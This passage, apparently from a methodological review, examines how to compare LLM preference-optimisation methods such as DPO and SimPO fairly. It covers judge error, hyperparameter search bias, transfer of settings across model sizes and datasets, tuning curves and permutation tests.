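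All four tests at 8B used the same eight trained models, so they are not independent confirmations. The p-value assumes that the groups were not chosen after seeing the scores, and it doesn't measure how much retraining would change the scores. Results from other models provide stronger support. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again outperformed every pointwise one on all three scores reported. On mathematics with Qwen2.5, the groups' scores overlapped at 7B but did not at 14B, where the pairwise methods were better by an average of 1.5 points. The mathematics scores are averages over four seeds, which appear to be for sampling answers, not for training.

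Although the methods shared a search space, they were not tuned equally. On Llama 8B, SimPO had seven settings, all with a learning rate of 6e-7, while NCA had 36. DPO and IPO had 18 each because the researchers skipped the lowest learning rate after seeing scores fall as the rate decreased. In total, the pairwise methods had 67 settings and the pointwise methods had 112, so extra tuning cannot explain the pairwise advantage. DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate on the grid, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest, so a wider range of learning rates might have improved any of them.

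A method with a high best score may not perform reliably across settings. ORPO had the best single result at 8B but the lowest top-three average among the pairwise methods, because its second- and third-best settings averaged only about 24.4%. A top-three average still depends on the size of the search, since three settings are 43% of SimPO's grid but only 8% of NCA's.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest why the gap depends on the model. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. Pointwise training therefore also makes the model adjust the overall level of its scores for each prompt, which may use capacity it needs to rank the responses. In a simulation with very small neural networks, the gap was clear at an intermediate size and disappeared once the networks were large enough to do both. If the explanation is right,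 a comparison on an easy task or with a very weak model might not show a difference that matters elsewhere.

### Judge errors and small test sets

Spangher and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in more than 3,500 runs. They trained summarisation models with two rewards, one from a reward model and one from a rule based on text overlap and length. They also trained a chat model to be helpful and harmless. The stated grid has three learning rates (1e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-5), three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a hyperparameter specific to each algorithm. Their version of DPO collected new preference pairs during training, so its results may not apply to DPO with a fixed dataset.

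They used reward and text overlap to select the best runs. A larger Gemma model then judged the models trained with a reward model against the SFT model on 200 prompts. The researchers put the judge's accuracy at 70%. Suppose that its errors are random and equally likely in both directions. If the true win rate is $p$ and the judge's accuracy is $a$, the expected observed win rate is

$$q=ap+(1-a)(1-p).$$

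The first term covers true wins that the judge labels correctly, and the second covers true losses that it labels as wins. With $a=0.7$, this simplifies to $q=0.3+0.4p$. A true win rate of 75% then appears as 60%, and a true win rate of 100% appears as 70%.

Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to give 80% power. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, 200 prompts give that power when the expected observed win rate is about 60%. Because the judge makes errors, this corresponds to a true win rate of about 75%. A true rate of 60% would appear as 54%, and detecting it with the same power would require about 1,220 prompts, or about 190 with a perfect judge.

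Comparing two of the trained algorithms is harder because both win rates are uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, 80% power requires an observed difference of about 14 points, which corresponds to a true difference of about 34. Using the same prompts for both could reduce these figures somewhat. The results may therefore identify a group of algorithms that beat the SFT model by a wide margin, but they can't reliably rank the algorithms within it. Spangher and colleagues' list of consistently strong algorithms (IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N) is easier to defend as a group than as a ranking.

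The correction uses a single accuracy figure, which won't suit every comparison because a judge probably makes more errors when two answers are close in quality. And if the 70% measures agreement with human labels, some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among people, as raters often disagreed in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

Random errors make wins and losses harder to tell apart, so they move the observed share of winning settings towards 50%, as seed variation does. Testing more prompts can correct for them. Systematic errors are a bigger problem because they can affect every setting in the same direction. If a judge favours long answers, a method that produces longer answers might win throughout the grid without being better. Testing more prompts or settings would make this mistaken result look more certain.

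A second judge can help detect such errors. Mahadik and Golebiowski gave the same answers to a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge and compared how they ranked nine DPO settings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.98 for the four larger models but −0.27 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the smallest model's answers may have been too similar to distinguish. High agreement makes it unlikely that the rankings reflect one judge's quirks, but both judges could share a bias.

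At least nine of the best learning rates that Spangher and colleagues report are 5e-7, which is not in their stated grid. One pass through the grid for 17 algorithms and three combinations of task and reward would take 1,377 runs, fewer than half the reported total. The remaining runs may include extra values or repeats. Most of the other best rates are 1e-7, the lowest value in the grid, so even lower rates might have worked better. Calculating a share of winning settings from this sweep would require knowing exactly which settings it included.

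### Transfer between model sizes

Mahadik and Golebiowski examined how DPO's best settings change with the model. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO. They trained every size with the same nine settings, which combined the three learning rates mentioned earlier with three values of β. Additional settings for particular sizes brought the total to 70. They evaluated the models on four chat benchmarks scored by a judge and seven benchmarks scored by fixed answers or rules, which they call static.

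The choice of setting affected the 4B model's Elo more than the decision to use DPO. The best and worst settings were 295 points apart, while DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points. If the 176 points refer to the best setting, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would win about a third of comparisons with it.

The ranking of the settings also changed with model size. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared settings were positively correlated between the 0.6B and 1.7B models (0.70) and among the 4B, 8B and 14B models (0.48 to 0.82). But all six correlations between one of the two small models and one of the three large ones were negative (−0.72 to −0.13), so settings that worked well for the small models tended to work badly for the large ones.

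Mahadik and Golebiowski trained each setting with only one seed, so the individual correlations are uncertain. With nine settings, a correlation must be about 0.7 or stronger to be statistically significant on its own, and only one of the six negative correlations is that strong. Seed variation tends to weaken correlations, so it is unlikely to make all six negative, but the six come from just five rankings and are not independent. The best learning rates also suggest a reversal, since they were 8e-6 and 4e-6 for the two smaller models but 4e-7 for all three larger ones. The reversal is therefore probably real for these models, though its size is uncertain.

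To measure the cost of copying a setting, the researchers used normalised regret, which is the difference between the best score and the chosen setting's score, divided by the difference between the best and worst scores:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\text{best}-\text{chosen}}{\text{best}-\text{worst}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. The 1.7B model's best setting had a regret of 1 on the 4B model, making it the worst of the shared settings. By contrast, the setting that led 30% of the way through the 4B model's training also finished first.

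Gorbatovski and colleagues found more consistency between Llama 3B and Llama 8B. Each method's scores depended on the ratio of learning rate to β in a similar way at both sizes, and DPO's best learning rate was 1e-6 for both. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen3 results, where the change came between 1.7B and 4B. But DPO's best learning rate for Mistral 7B on the same datasets was 3e-7, so similar size is not enough for settings to transfer.

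### Transfer between datasets and benchmarks

Mahadik and Golebiowski repeated the nine shared settings with UltraFeedback as the preference data, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows the best setting for each dataset, according to all eleven benchmarks combined, and the regret from using it on the other dataset.

| Size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
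|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on either dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. This may not be due only to the content of the preference pairs. UltraFeedback is smaller, so those runs had 469 parameter updates instead of 2,031, and a higher learning rate could partly compensate for the shorter training. The best settings are at the edges of the grid, so the true optima may be further apart or outside the tested range. A user who changes datasets has the same practical problem whether the cause is the content or the number of updates.

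The UltraFeedback results suggest that Gorbatovski and colleagues may not have tried high enough learning rates for DPO on Llama 8B. They used the same preference dataset, and DPO did best at their highest rate, 1e-6. In Mahadik and Golebiowski's experiments, the 8B model did best at 4e-6. The comparison is rough because the models and best values of β differ, and Mistral 7B did best at the lowest rate. But if DPO was under-tuned on Llama 8B, its position just behind the other three pairwise methods could easily change.

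The best setting also depends on the benchmark. Mahadik and Golebiowski compared the rankings of DPO settings produced by each pair of benchmarks. Depending on model size, the average correlation was 0.47 to 0.84 between chat benchmarks, but only −0.10 to 0.27 between static benchmarks. This isn't surprising, since the static benchmarks cover skills as different as mathematics and following formatting instructions. At 8B, the combined chat score was highest at a learning rate of 4e-7 and the combined static score at 4e-6, the lowest and highest rates tested for that model. Either setting could therefore look better if a paper reported only one group of benchmarks.

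Validation loss, the average DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training, can also be a poor guide for choosing hyperparameters. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and for the 0.6B model it selected the worst setting. This is partly because β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. However, comparing learning rates separately at each β still did not give consistent results across model sizes.

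Changing the training signal can change which setting is best, even when the task stays the same. When Spangher and colleagues used DPO for summarisation, the best KL weight was 0.05 with the rule-based reward, the lowest value in the grid, and 0.30 with the reward model, the highest.

### How these shifts can change a share

The share of settings at which a new method beats the baseline changes when settings that suit the baseline on one model don't suit it on another. In an invented example, the new method scores 50 at every learning rate on both a small and a large model. DPO's best score is 53 on both, but it does best at a high rate on the small model and a low rate on the large one.

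| Learning rate | New method, both models | DPO, small model | DPO, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 50 | 48 | 53 |
| 2e-6 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| 4e-6 | 50 | 53 | 46 |

The new method wins at one of three rates on the small model and two of three on the large one, so its share of wins rises from 33% to 67%. But when both methods are tuned, DPO scores 3 points higher on each model. A change of dataset, benchmark or judge can have the same effect. The share can also stay the same while the wins move to different settings, so a user who copies a winning setting from the small model could lose on the large one.

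The four studies do not support a universal range of learning rates that would avoid this problem. Spangher and colleagues found that, with a 2B model, DPO did best at 1e-7 on all three combinations of task and reward. Mahadik and Golebiowski found that a rate 40 times higher gave the best chat scores for a 1.7B model. On Reddit summaries, which Spangher and colleagues also used, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a best rate of 7e-7 with Llama 3B. Differences in the models, datasets and training procedures probably all contribute. A grid that surrounds the best DPO setting in one experiment could miss it in another, and the share of settings at which DPO loses would then be little evidence of how DPO performs when properly tuned.

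## Comparing the best setting that each method finds

Many papers report only each method's highest score, which avoids having to decide how many poor settings to include in the comparison. But the highest score also depends on how many settings researchers try, and they often try far more for one method than for another.

### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose that all settings of a method are equally good and that their scores differ only through random variation, with standard deviation σ. Researchers who train $n$ settings and report the highest score will usually report a lucky run. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability that all $n$ scores lie less than $x$ standard deviations above the true value is $\Phi(x)^n$. The highest score therefore exceeds the true value by an average of

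$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the highest score, in σ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.23 |

The best score from 24 runs of a method is on average 1.10σ higher than the best score from three runs of an equally good method. The method with 24 runs will have the higher best score 89% of the time, because each of the 27 runs is equally likely to score highest. On AlpacaEval 2, the choice of prompts gives many win rates a standard error of about 1.3 points, which would make the average advantage 1.4 points. Using the same prompts for every run reduces this advantage, and seed variation increases it.

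In a real search, some settings are better than others, and a longer search is more likely to include a good one. Luck biases the best score less if one setting is far ahead of the rest, because a lucky run at another setting is then unlikely to overtake it. A high score from a long search can therefore combine luck, which a repeat run would not reproduce, with a real gain that a user could get only by searching about as widely.

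### Published search ranges

*ξ-DPO* proposes a method meant to need almost no search. It replaces SimPO's β and γ with one target margin, ξ. For each pair, the method divides the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Training pushes this ratio towards ξ. The user sets ξ from the SFT model's ratios before training, using the 95th percentile if a strong reward model labelled the pairs and the 99.9th percentile if a weaker one did.

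The paper lists three values of β to search for DPO, 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, and these two percentiles for ξ-DPO. Other papers list different ranges for SimPO. One is *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose method learns SimPO's margin from the data instead of fixing it.

| Paper | DPO | SimPO | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 3 | 12 | Four for every method |
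| *ξ-DPO* | 3 | 24 | One fixed rate per model |
| Jang and colleagues | 3 | 18 | Not included in the count |
| *Pre-DPO* | 7 | 12 | Four more for the two best combinations |

ξ-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on all four models, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. If the listed ranges are complete, the bias from the number of tries favoured SimPO, so it can't explain this lead. The researchers did try more than two percentiles, however. In sensitivity checks on two of the datasets, they scored four percentiles each on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they used for the main comparison. The percentile in the main results had the highest score both times. Even if these checks influenced the choice, four tries would give an average excess of only 1.03σ, still well below SimPO's 1.95σ.

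The checks also show that having so few options is risky. Using the 99.9th percentile on the dataset that needed the 95th reduced the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the SFT model's 24.0%. The learning rates came from an earlier method, AlphaDPO, so ξ-DPO benefited from any tuning behind them, but rates chosen for ξ-DPO might have suited it better.

A baseline tuned with the same number of tries can still be stronger in one paper than in another. Three of the papers trained DPO from Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same preference data and list the same three values of β. DPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.8% for Meng and colleagues, 25.4% for Jang and colleagues and 20.3% in *ξ-DPO*. The SFT model scored between 17.1% and 19.0% in all three, so DPO's gain over it ranged from 1.3 to 9.7 points. Differences in learning rates, code or the sampling of answers might explain part of this variation.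 ξ-DPO's lead of 12.9 points over DPO on this model is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

### The two-stage search in *Pre-DPO*

*Pre-DPO* gives DPO and SimPO more similar numbers of runs. It first compares combinations of the other hyperparameters at a learning rate of 6e-7, then varies the learning rate for only the best two. This takes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, whereas full grids would take 35 and 60. If scores differed only by noise with standard deviation σ, SimPO's five extra runs would raise its expected best score by only 0.13σ.

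However, the first stage can discard a good β because it performs badly at a learning rate of 6e-7. Keeping two candidates reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The ranges may also have been too narrow. SimPO's best β was 2.5, the higher of its two options, for all four models, and nine of the sixteen final settings in the paper used the highest learning rate. Meng and colleagues mention in a footnote that a β of about 10 worked better in some of their experiments, so a wider search might have improved SimPO.

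Pre-DPO also needs a larger search than its baselines. It trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses that model as the reference when training the original SFT model again with DPO. If the second search is as long as DPO's, a Pre-DPO result takes 30 or 35 runs. The researchers compared Pre-DPO with DPO trained for two epochs, which matches the compute used to train one final model but not the compute used in the search. Doubling DPO's search from 15 to 30 runs would add about 0.3σ to its best score through luck, or 0.4 points if σ is 1.3. Pre-DPO's average gain was 2.5 points, so luck from the extra runs is unlikely to explain it, though a longer DPO search might also have found a better setting.

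### Stronger baselines in the SimPO experiments

Meng and colleagues suspected that earlier work had used weak baselines, so they tuned every method themselves. They first tried three batch sizes and three training lengths, and found that the same batch size and training length generally worked best for all methods. For one of their base models, Llama-3-Base, they also tested five sampling temperatures with DPO and used the chosen temperature for every method. If this choice favoured any method, it would be DPO. They found that many DPO variants had no advantage over DPO.

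SimPO still had more tries. If the researchers ran full grids with all four learning rates, DPO had 12 settings and SimPO had 48. If the two methods were equally good, SimPO's best score would be higher 80% of the time, and higher by 0.60σ on average, or about 0.8 points if σ is 1.3. Its actual leads in length-controlled win rate were between 3.8 and 6.4 points. Luck in the search could explain leads that large only if σ were several times larger.

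R-DPO also has 48 settings, which combine three values of β, four of α and the learning rates. SimPO beat R-DPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points, so SimPO's advantage doesn't depend on a longer search. R-DPO's lead over DPO averaged only 0.75 points across the four models, and it lost to DPO on one of them. Trying four times as many settings could produce a lead of about that size even if the two methods were equally good.

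### When equal numbers of tries are unfair

A method with more hyperparameters usually needs more tries to find a good setting. Suppose that good results require each hyperparameter to fall within the best third of its range. A random setting then has a 1/9 chance of being good if there are two hyperparameters and a 1/27 chance if there are three. Twelve random tries would find a good setting 76% of the time with two hyperparameters and 36% of the time with three. With three, it would take about 37 tries to reach 76%.

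Whether the second method should get those extra tries depends on what the comparison is for. A user who can do only twelve runs should compare the methods at twelve runs each, because being hard to tune is a disadvantage. To learn which method can achieve the better result, researchers should extend both searches until further tries stop helping. Too few tries can make either a new method or a baseline look worse than it is.

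Runs can also differ in how long they take. Jang and colleagues report that one run took 2.0 hours for DPO, 1.5 for SimPO and 3.7 for IRPO on the same hardware. The 27 hours they list for SimPO's 18 combinations would cover 13 DPO settings or seven IRPO settings. They say they tuned the baselines "without considering fairness of cost" and list the number of hyperparameters beside each method's scores so that readers can take this into account.

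That number leaves out some choices. The paper reports results for IRPO with and without length normalisation, each with three values of β. With Mistral-7B as the base model, IRPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.8% with length normalisation and 12.9% without it, compared with 15.1% for DPO. A reader who takes the better version of IRPO for each benchmark is choosing from six settings for IRPO but only three for DPO.

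### From one search to a tuning curve

Tuning curves, which plot the expected best score against the number of settings tried, let readers compare methods at the budget they have. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to estimate the curve from a search that researchers have already run. (Later papers cite this work as Dodge et al.)

They assume random search, in which every setting is an independent draw from the search space. The best of $k$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $k$ scores are, which happens with probability $P(V\le v)^k$. The proportion of observed scores that are no higher than $v$ provides an estimate of $P(V\le v)$. With $B$ observed scores in ascending order, $s_1\le\dots\le s_B$, the expected best of $k$ is then

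$$\hat V_k=\sum_{i=1}^{B}s_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^k\right].$$

The term in brackets is the estimated probability that $s_i$ is the best of the $k$ scores. Card and colleagues make no claims about budgets larger than $B$.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is biased and found that it tends to be too low. The formula treats the $k$ scores as draws with replacement, so the same run can appear more than once in a search. The unbiased alternative averages the best score over every group of $k$ different runs:

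$$\hat U_k=\sum_{i=k}^{B}s_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{B}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts all the groups, and the numerator counts those in which $s_i$ is the highest score.

Suppose that researchers tried five random settings for each of two methods. These scores are invented:

- Method A scored 46, 47, 48, 49 and 50.
- Method B scored 30, 38, 44, 45 and 54.

For a budget of three, there are ten possible groups of B's runs. The best score is 54 in six of them, 45 in three and 44 in one, so the unbiased estimate is $(6\times54+3\times45+44)/10=50.3$. The full curves are:

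| Settings tried | A, unbiased | B, unbiased | A, original | B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 49.8 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 50.9 |

A is the better choice for someone who can try only one or two settings, and B is better for someone who can try three or more. A wins 80% of random pairs of settings, but that percentage alone would not show that B is better for someone who can try more settings. With the original estimator, the curves cross at four settings instead of three.

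An unbiased estimator isn't always more accurate. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares these two estimators with a third and finds that the unbiased one varies the most from search to search. The original balances bias and variance. In the example, the unbiased estimate for five settings is the highest observed score, so it depends entirely on one run.

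Card and colleagues found a crossing like this in real data. They trained two kinds of text classifier to sort sentences into five levels of sentiment, using 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten settings, and a convolutional neural network did better for larger budgets. In another experiment, they measured the budget in training time, and the preferred way of representing words changed twice as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days. Measuring the budget in time would also account for DPO, SimPO and IRPO runs taking different amounts of time.

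Many preference-optimisation studies search a grid instead of drawing random settings. The unbiased formula then gives the average result for someone who picks $k$ different settings from that grid at random. It is unsuitable for an adaptive search such as the one in *Pre-DPO*, because the second stage would make the formula overestimate how well a short random search does.

### Confidence bands

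A tuning curve is an estimate. If a repeat of B's best run scored 48 instead of 54, B's curve would stay below A's at every budget. Tang and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed scores, are poor for the original estimator. Resampling cannot produce a score above the best one observed.

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that have exactly the stated coverage, even in small samples, without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The bands are simultaneous, meaning that a 95% band contains the whole true curve in 95% of repeated searches. Readers can therefore look for the budget at which two methods separate, and the stated confidence level still holds. It would not hold with an ordinary interval at each budget, because readers could choose the most favourable budget after seeing the results.

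The paper also recommends the median tuning curve over the mean. The median best score of $k$ tries is the score at the quantile $q$ for which $q^k=0.5$, so $q=0.5^{1/k}$. With two tries, this is the 71st percentile of a method's scores, and with three it is the 79th. The comparison at the 75th percentile by Ahrabian and colleagues is therefore relevant to someone with a small tuning budget.

The same relation determines how many runs an interval needs. The probability that all $B$ observed scores fall below the median best of $k$ is $0.5^{B/k}$. If this exceeds 2.5%, the highest observed score can't serve as the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval without further assumptions, so $B$ must be at least 5.3 times $k$. A search of 24 settings can provide an upper limit for budgets of up to four settings, and a search of 50 for budgets of up to nine. Simultaneous bands need somewhat more runs.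 The five scores in the invented example are too few even for a budget of one, so they can't establish that the curves really cross.

### New prompts and new seeds for the chosen setting

A tuning curve estimates the best observed score, including any luck, so it does not remove the bias of the maximum. To remove it, researchers have to choose a setting using one set of scores and report that setting's score from another set. Card and colleagues describe the usual way of doing this in language research, which is to choose the best model on validation data and report its performance on separate test data.

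In preference optimisation, testing the highest-scoring model on new prompts removes only part of the selection bias. Suppose that 24 settings are equally good, that their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that seeds and prompts each contribute half of the variance. The highest score will be about 3.9 points too high on average. On new prompts, the same trained model will still score about 2 points above the method's true average, because the researchers also selected it for a lucky seed. Another user who trains with the same setting shouldn't expect this advantage. Retraining with new seeds and testing on new prompts removes both parts of the bias.

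The run that won the search should not count towards the final average. Averaging it with four new runs would keep about a fifth of the bias from selecting a lucky seed, even if the evaluation uses new prompts. Training each method's chosen setting with five new seeds takes ten runs in total, fewer than the 15 that *Pre-DPO* used to tune DPO for one model.

If researchers choose settings on half of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and report results on the other half, a standard error of 1.3 points rises to about 1.8. They could instead choose settings on a separate collection of prompts and report results on the full benchmark. Those prompts should resemble the benchmark's, since Mahadik and Golebiowski found that the best setting can differ between benchmarks.

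Researchers can also draw a tuning curve from held-out scores. They rank the runs by their scores on the selection prompts, then apply the weights in $\hat U_k$ to their scores on the reporting prompts. If B's best run in the example scored 52 on the reporting prompts and nothing else changed, B's expected result for a budget of three settings would fall from 50.3 to 49.1, just below A's 49.5. For a budget of four, B would still lead, by 50.6 to 49.8.

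## What a claim of robust improvement requires

Authors who call an improvement robust may mean that it survives retraining, that it survives proper tuning of the baseline, that it holds at most settings, or that it carries over to other models. Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports another, so each needs its own runs:

| Claim | Runs needed | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Better at one setting | Several seeds of both methods at a setting fixed in advance | Average difference with its interval |
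| Better when both are tuned | A search of stated size for each method, then new seeds at the chosen settings | Difference on prompts that played no part in the search |
| Better over most of a search space | Both methods at many settings, with separate runs of the baseline | Average difference, share of winning settings and list of differences |
| Better across models, datasets and judges | The same comparison for each combination | Result for every combination, including losses |

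### Repeating the search as well as the training

Retraining each method's chosen setting with new seeds removes the effect of a lucky winning run, but the result still depends on one hyperparameter search, and a second search might have chosen a different setting. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by repeating each search 20 times on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. On average, the final score varied about as much between searches as between initial weights. It varied most with the choice of training and test examples.

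Repeating a 12-run hyperparameter search five times takes 60 runs per method. Searching once and then training the chosen setting five more times takes 17. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, searching only once took 21 hours instead of 1,070. This approach worked best when they varied the data, the data order and the initial weights together. When they varied only the initial weights, even 100 new runs were no more informative than about two full repeats of the search. For preference optimisation, this suggests drawing a new random sample of the preference pairs for each run instead of only shuffling the same pairs.

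### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. They train both methods $k$ times and count how often A wins:

$$\hat P(A>B)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A_i>B_i]$$

This looks like the matched share, but here $i$ numbers repeated runs, not settings. Both runs in a pair should use the same data and seed where possible, so that some of the random variation cancels. (The paper's appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A+\sigma_B$. For independent runs it is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$, so pairing helps less than that formula implies.)

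Under the rule, A counts as better if the 95% interval for this probability has a lower limit above 0.5 and an upper limit above 0.75. The second condition is needed because, with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The researchers chose 0.75 because it separated random fluctuations from published improvements well on all five tasks, but they say the research community should settle the value. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a 75% chance that A scores higher corresponds to a gain of $0.95\sigma$. The average published improvement in their data was about $2\sigma$, or a 92% chance.

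In simulations with 50 runs per method, the rule wrongly accepted an improvement about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing a single run of each method wrongly accepted an improvement about 10% of the time and missed 75% of meaningful ones.

The condition on the upper limit is weak, because it requires only that the data do not rule out 0.75. Suppose that A wins 39 of 60 pairs, a proportion of 0.65. The bootstrap interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.77, so A passes. If A wins 78 of 120 pairs, the same proportion, the interval narrows to about 0.57 to 0.73, and A fails. A researcher with a modest improvement could therefore improve the chance of passing by collecting fewer pairs. A claim that the probability is at least 0.75 would require the lower limit to exceed 0.75.

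The recommended sample size is also optimistic. The paper gives 29 runs per method for a 95% chance of detecting a probability of 0.75, based on a test that compares every run of A with every run of B. If only the matched pairs count, as in the formula above, about 40 runs per method are needed.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, published a related measure a few months later, for algorithms that learn to play video games. Their probability of improvement is the chance that a run of A beats a run of B on the same task, averaged over $M$ tasks:

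$$P(A>B)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(A_m>B_m)$$

They applied it to algorithms whose developers had claimed an improvement over an earlier one. On a benchmark of 16 games, with ten runs per game, several of the new algorithms had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the earlier one. In one case the chance was only 40% to 50%.

If hyperparameter settings replace the tasks, the formula gives the chance that one run of A beats one run of the other method at a randomly chosen shared setting. This differs from the share of settings at which A is truly better. In the earlier example, A is better by half a standard deviation at every setting, but the probability of improvement stays at 64% however many seeds the researchers use.

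Agarwal and colleagues point out that this measure, like any count of wins, ignores the size of a gain. They also advise against significance tests, because labelling results "significant" or "not significant" makes them easy to misread. Both objections apply to the 0.75 rule. The probability is useful alongside an average difference but shouldn't replace it.

### Specification curves

A similar problem arises when researchers can analyse one dataset in many defensible ways. In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed running all the reasonable analyses and testing the results jointly. They published a later version, *Specification Curve Analysis*, in 2020.

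Their main example is a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths. They listed 1,728 reasonable analyses, which differed in the storms they excluded, the measure of femininity, the type of regression and other choices. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and 1,704 of the 1,728 (98.6%) had the predicted sign. To find out how surprising this is, they constructed a null distribution, the results to expect if names had no effect:

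1. Run all the analyses on the real data and calculate a summary, such as the share with the most common sign.
2. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes. This breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged.
3. Run all 1,728 analyses on the shuffled data and calculate the same summary.
4. Repeat the shuffling and the analyses 500 times.
5. Take as the p-value the proportion of shuffled datasets whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one, counting exact ties as half.

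They applied the same test to an experiment in which researchers sent employers invented CVs with distinctively Black or other names. The figures below come from the 2015 version:

| Finding | Analyses with the predicted sign | p-value of this share | p-value of the median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.156 | 0.459 |
| Black names receive fewer callbacks | 90 of 90 | 0.125 | below 0.002 |
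| Black names benefit less from a better CV | 79 of 90 | 0.13 | 0.030 |

All 90 analyses agreed, but this was not significant (p = 0.125). The analyses used the same applications and resembled one another, so they tended to agree even when names had no effect. All 90 agreed in a quarter of the shuffled datasets, and the p-value is half of that because ties count as half and no result can be more extreme than 90 out of 90. The median effect was far more informative because it included the size of the estimates.

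The joint test also tolerates faulty individual analyses. In simulations for the 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues ran five regressions whose assumptions did not hold. Each regression gave false positives more than 40% of the time, while the joint test, which uses resampling, did so only 5% of the time or slightly more.

Unlike the analyses in a specification curve, each setting in a hyperparameter sweep involves a new training run, so additional settings can provide new evidence. But comparisons that share a baseline run are correlated, much as analyses of the same data are in a specification curve. No joint test can show that the researchers chose a reasonable set of settings. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will disagree about which analyses belong in a specification curve.

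### Swapping method labels

Researchers can test for a difference between two methods across a hyperparameter sweep by shuffling the method labels. Suppose that A and B have each run at the same settings with five seeds. If the choice of method made no difference, the ten scores at a setting would come from one distribution, and any five of them could equally well have been A's. Researchers therefore relabel five randomly chosen runs at each setting as A and the other five as B, recalculate the average difference, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of relabellings that give an average difference at least as far from zero as the real one. Researchers use a random sample because there are too many relabellings to try them all, with 252 for one setting and about $7\times10^{28}$ for twelve.

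In the earlier invented example, A's score minus B's was +2, −1 and +5 at the low, middle and high learning rates. With one run of each method per setting, swapping the labels at a setting reverses the sign of its difference. This gives eight equally likely totals: ±8, ±6, ±4 and ±2. The actual total is 6, and four of the eight are at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 50%.

Swapping is valid only if the two methods were truly interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Several common designs break this condition:

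- If a single DPO run serves as the baseline for every setting, its label can't change at one setting and stay the same at another.
- DPO and SimPO use β on different scales, so runs with the same β are not comparable. If the researchers drew each method's settings at random from its own search space, they can instead shuffle labels across the whole collection, keeping all seeds of a setting together.
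- If they added settings after seeing that A did well there, the real labels had an advantage that the shuffled ones lack.

Shared test prompts are not a problem, because every model answered them whatever its label. However, the conclusion then applies only to those prompts.

A low p-value means that the choice of method matters at some settings, but not necessarily that A is better at most of them, since a large gain at three settings out of twelve could produce the same result. A claim about most of a search space also needs an estimate of how the differences vary across settings.

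### Resampling settings, seeds and prompts

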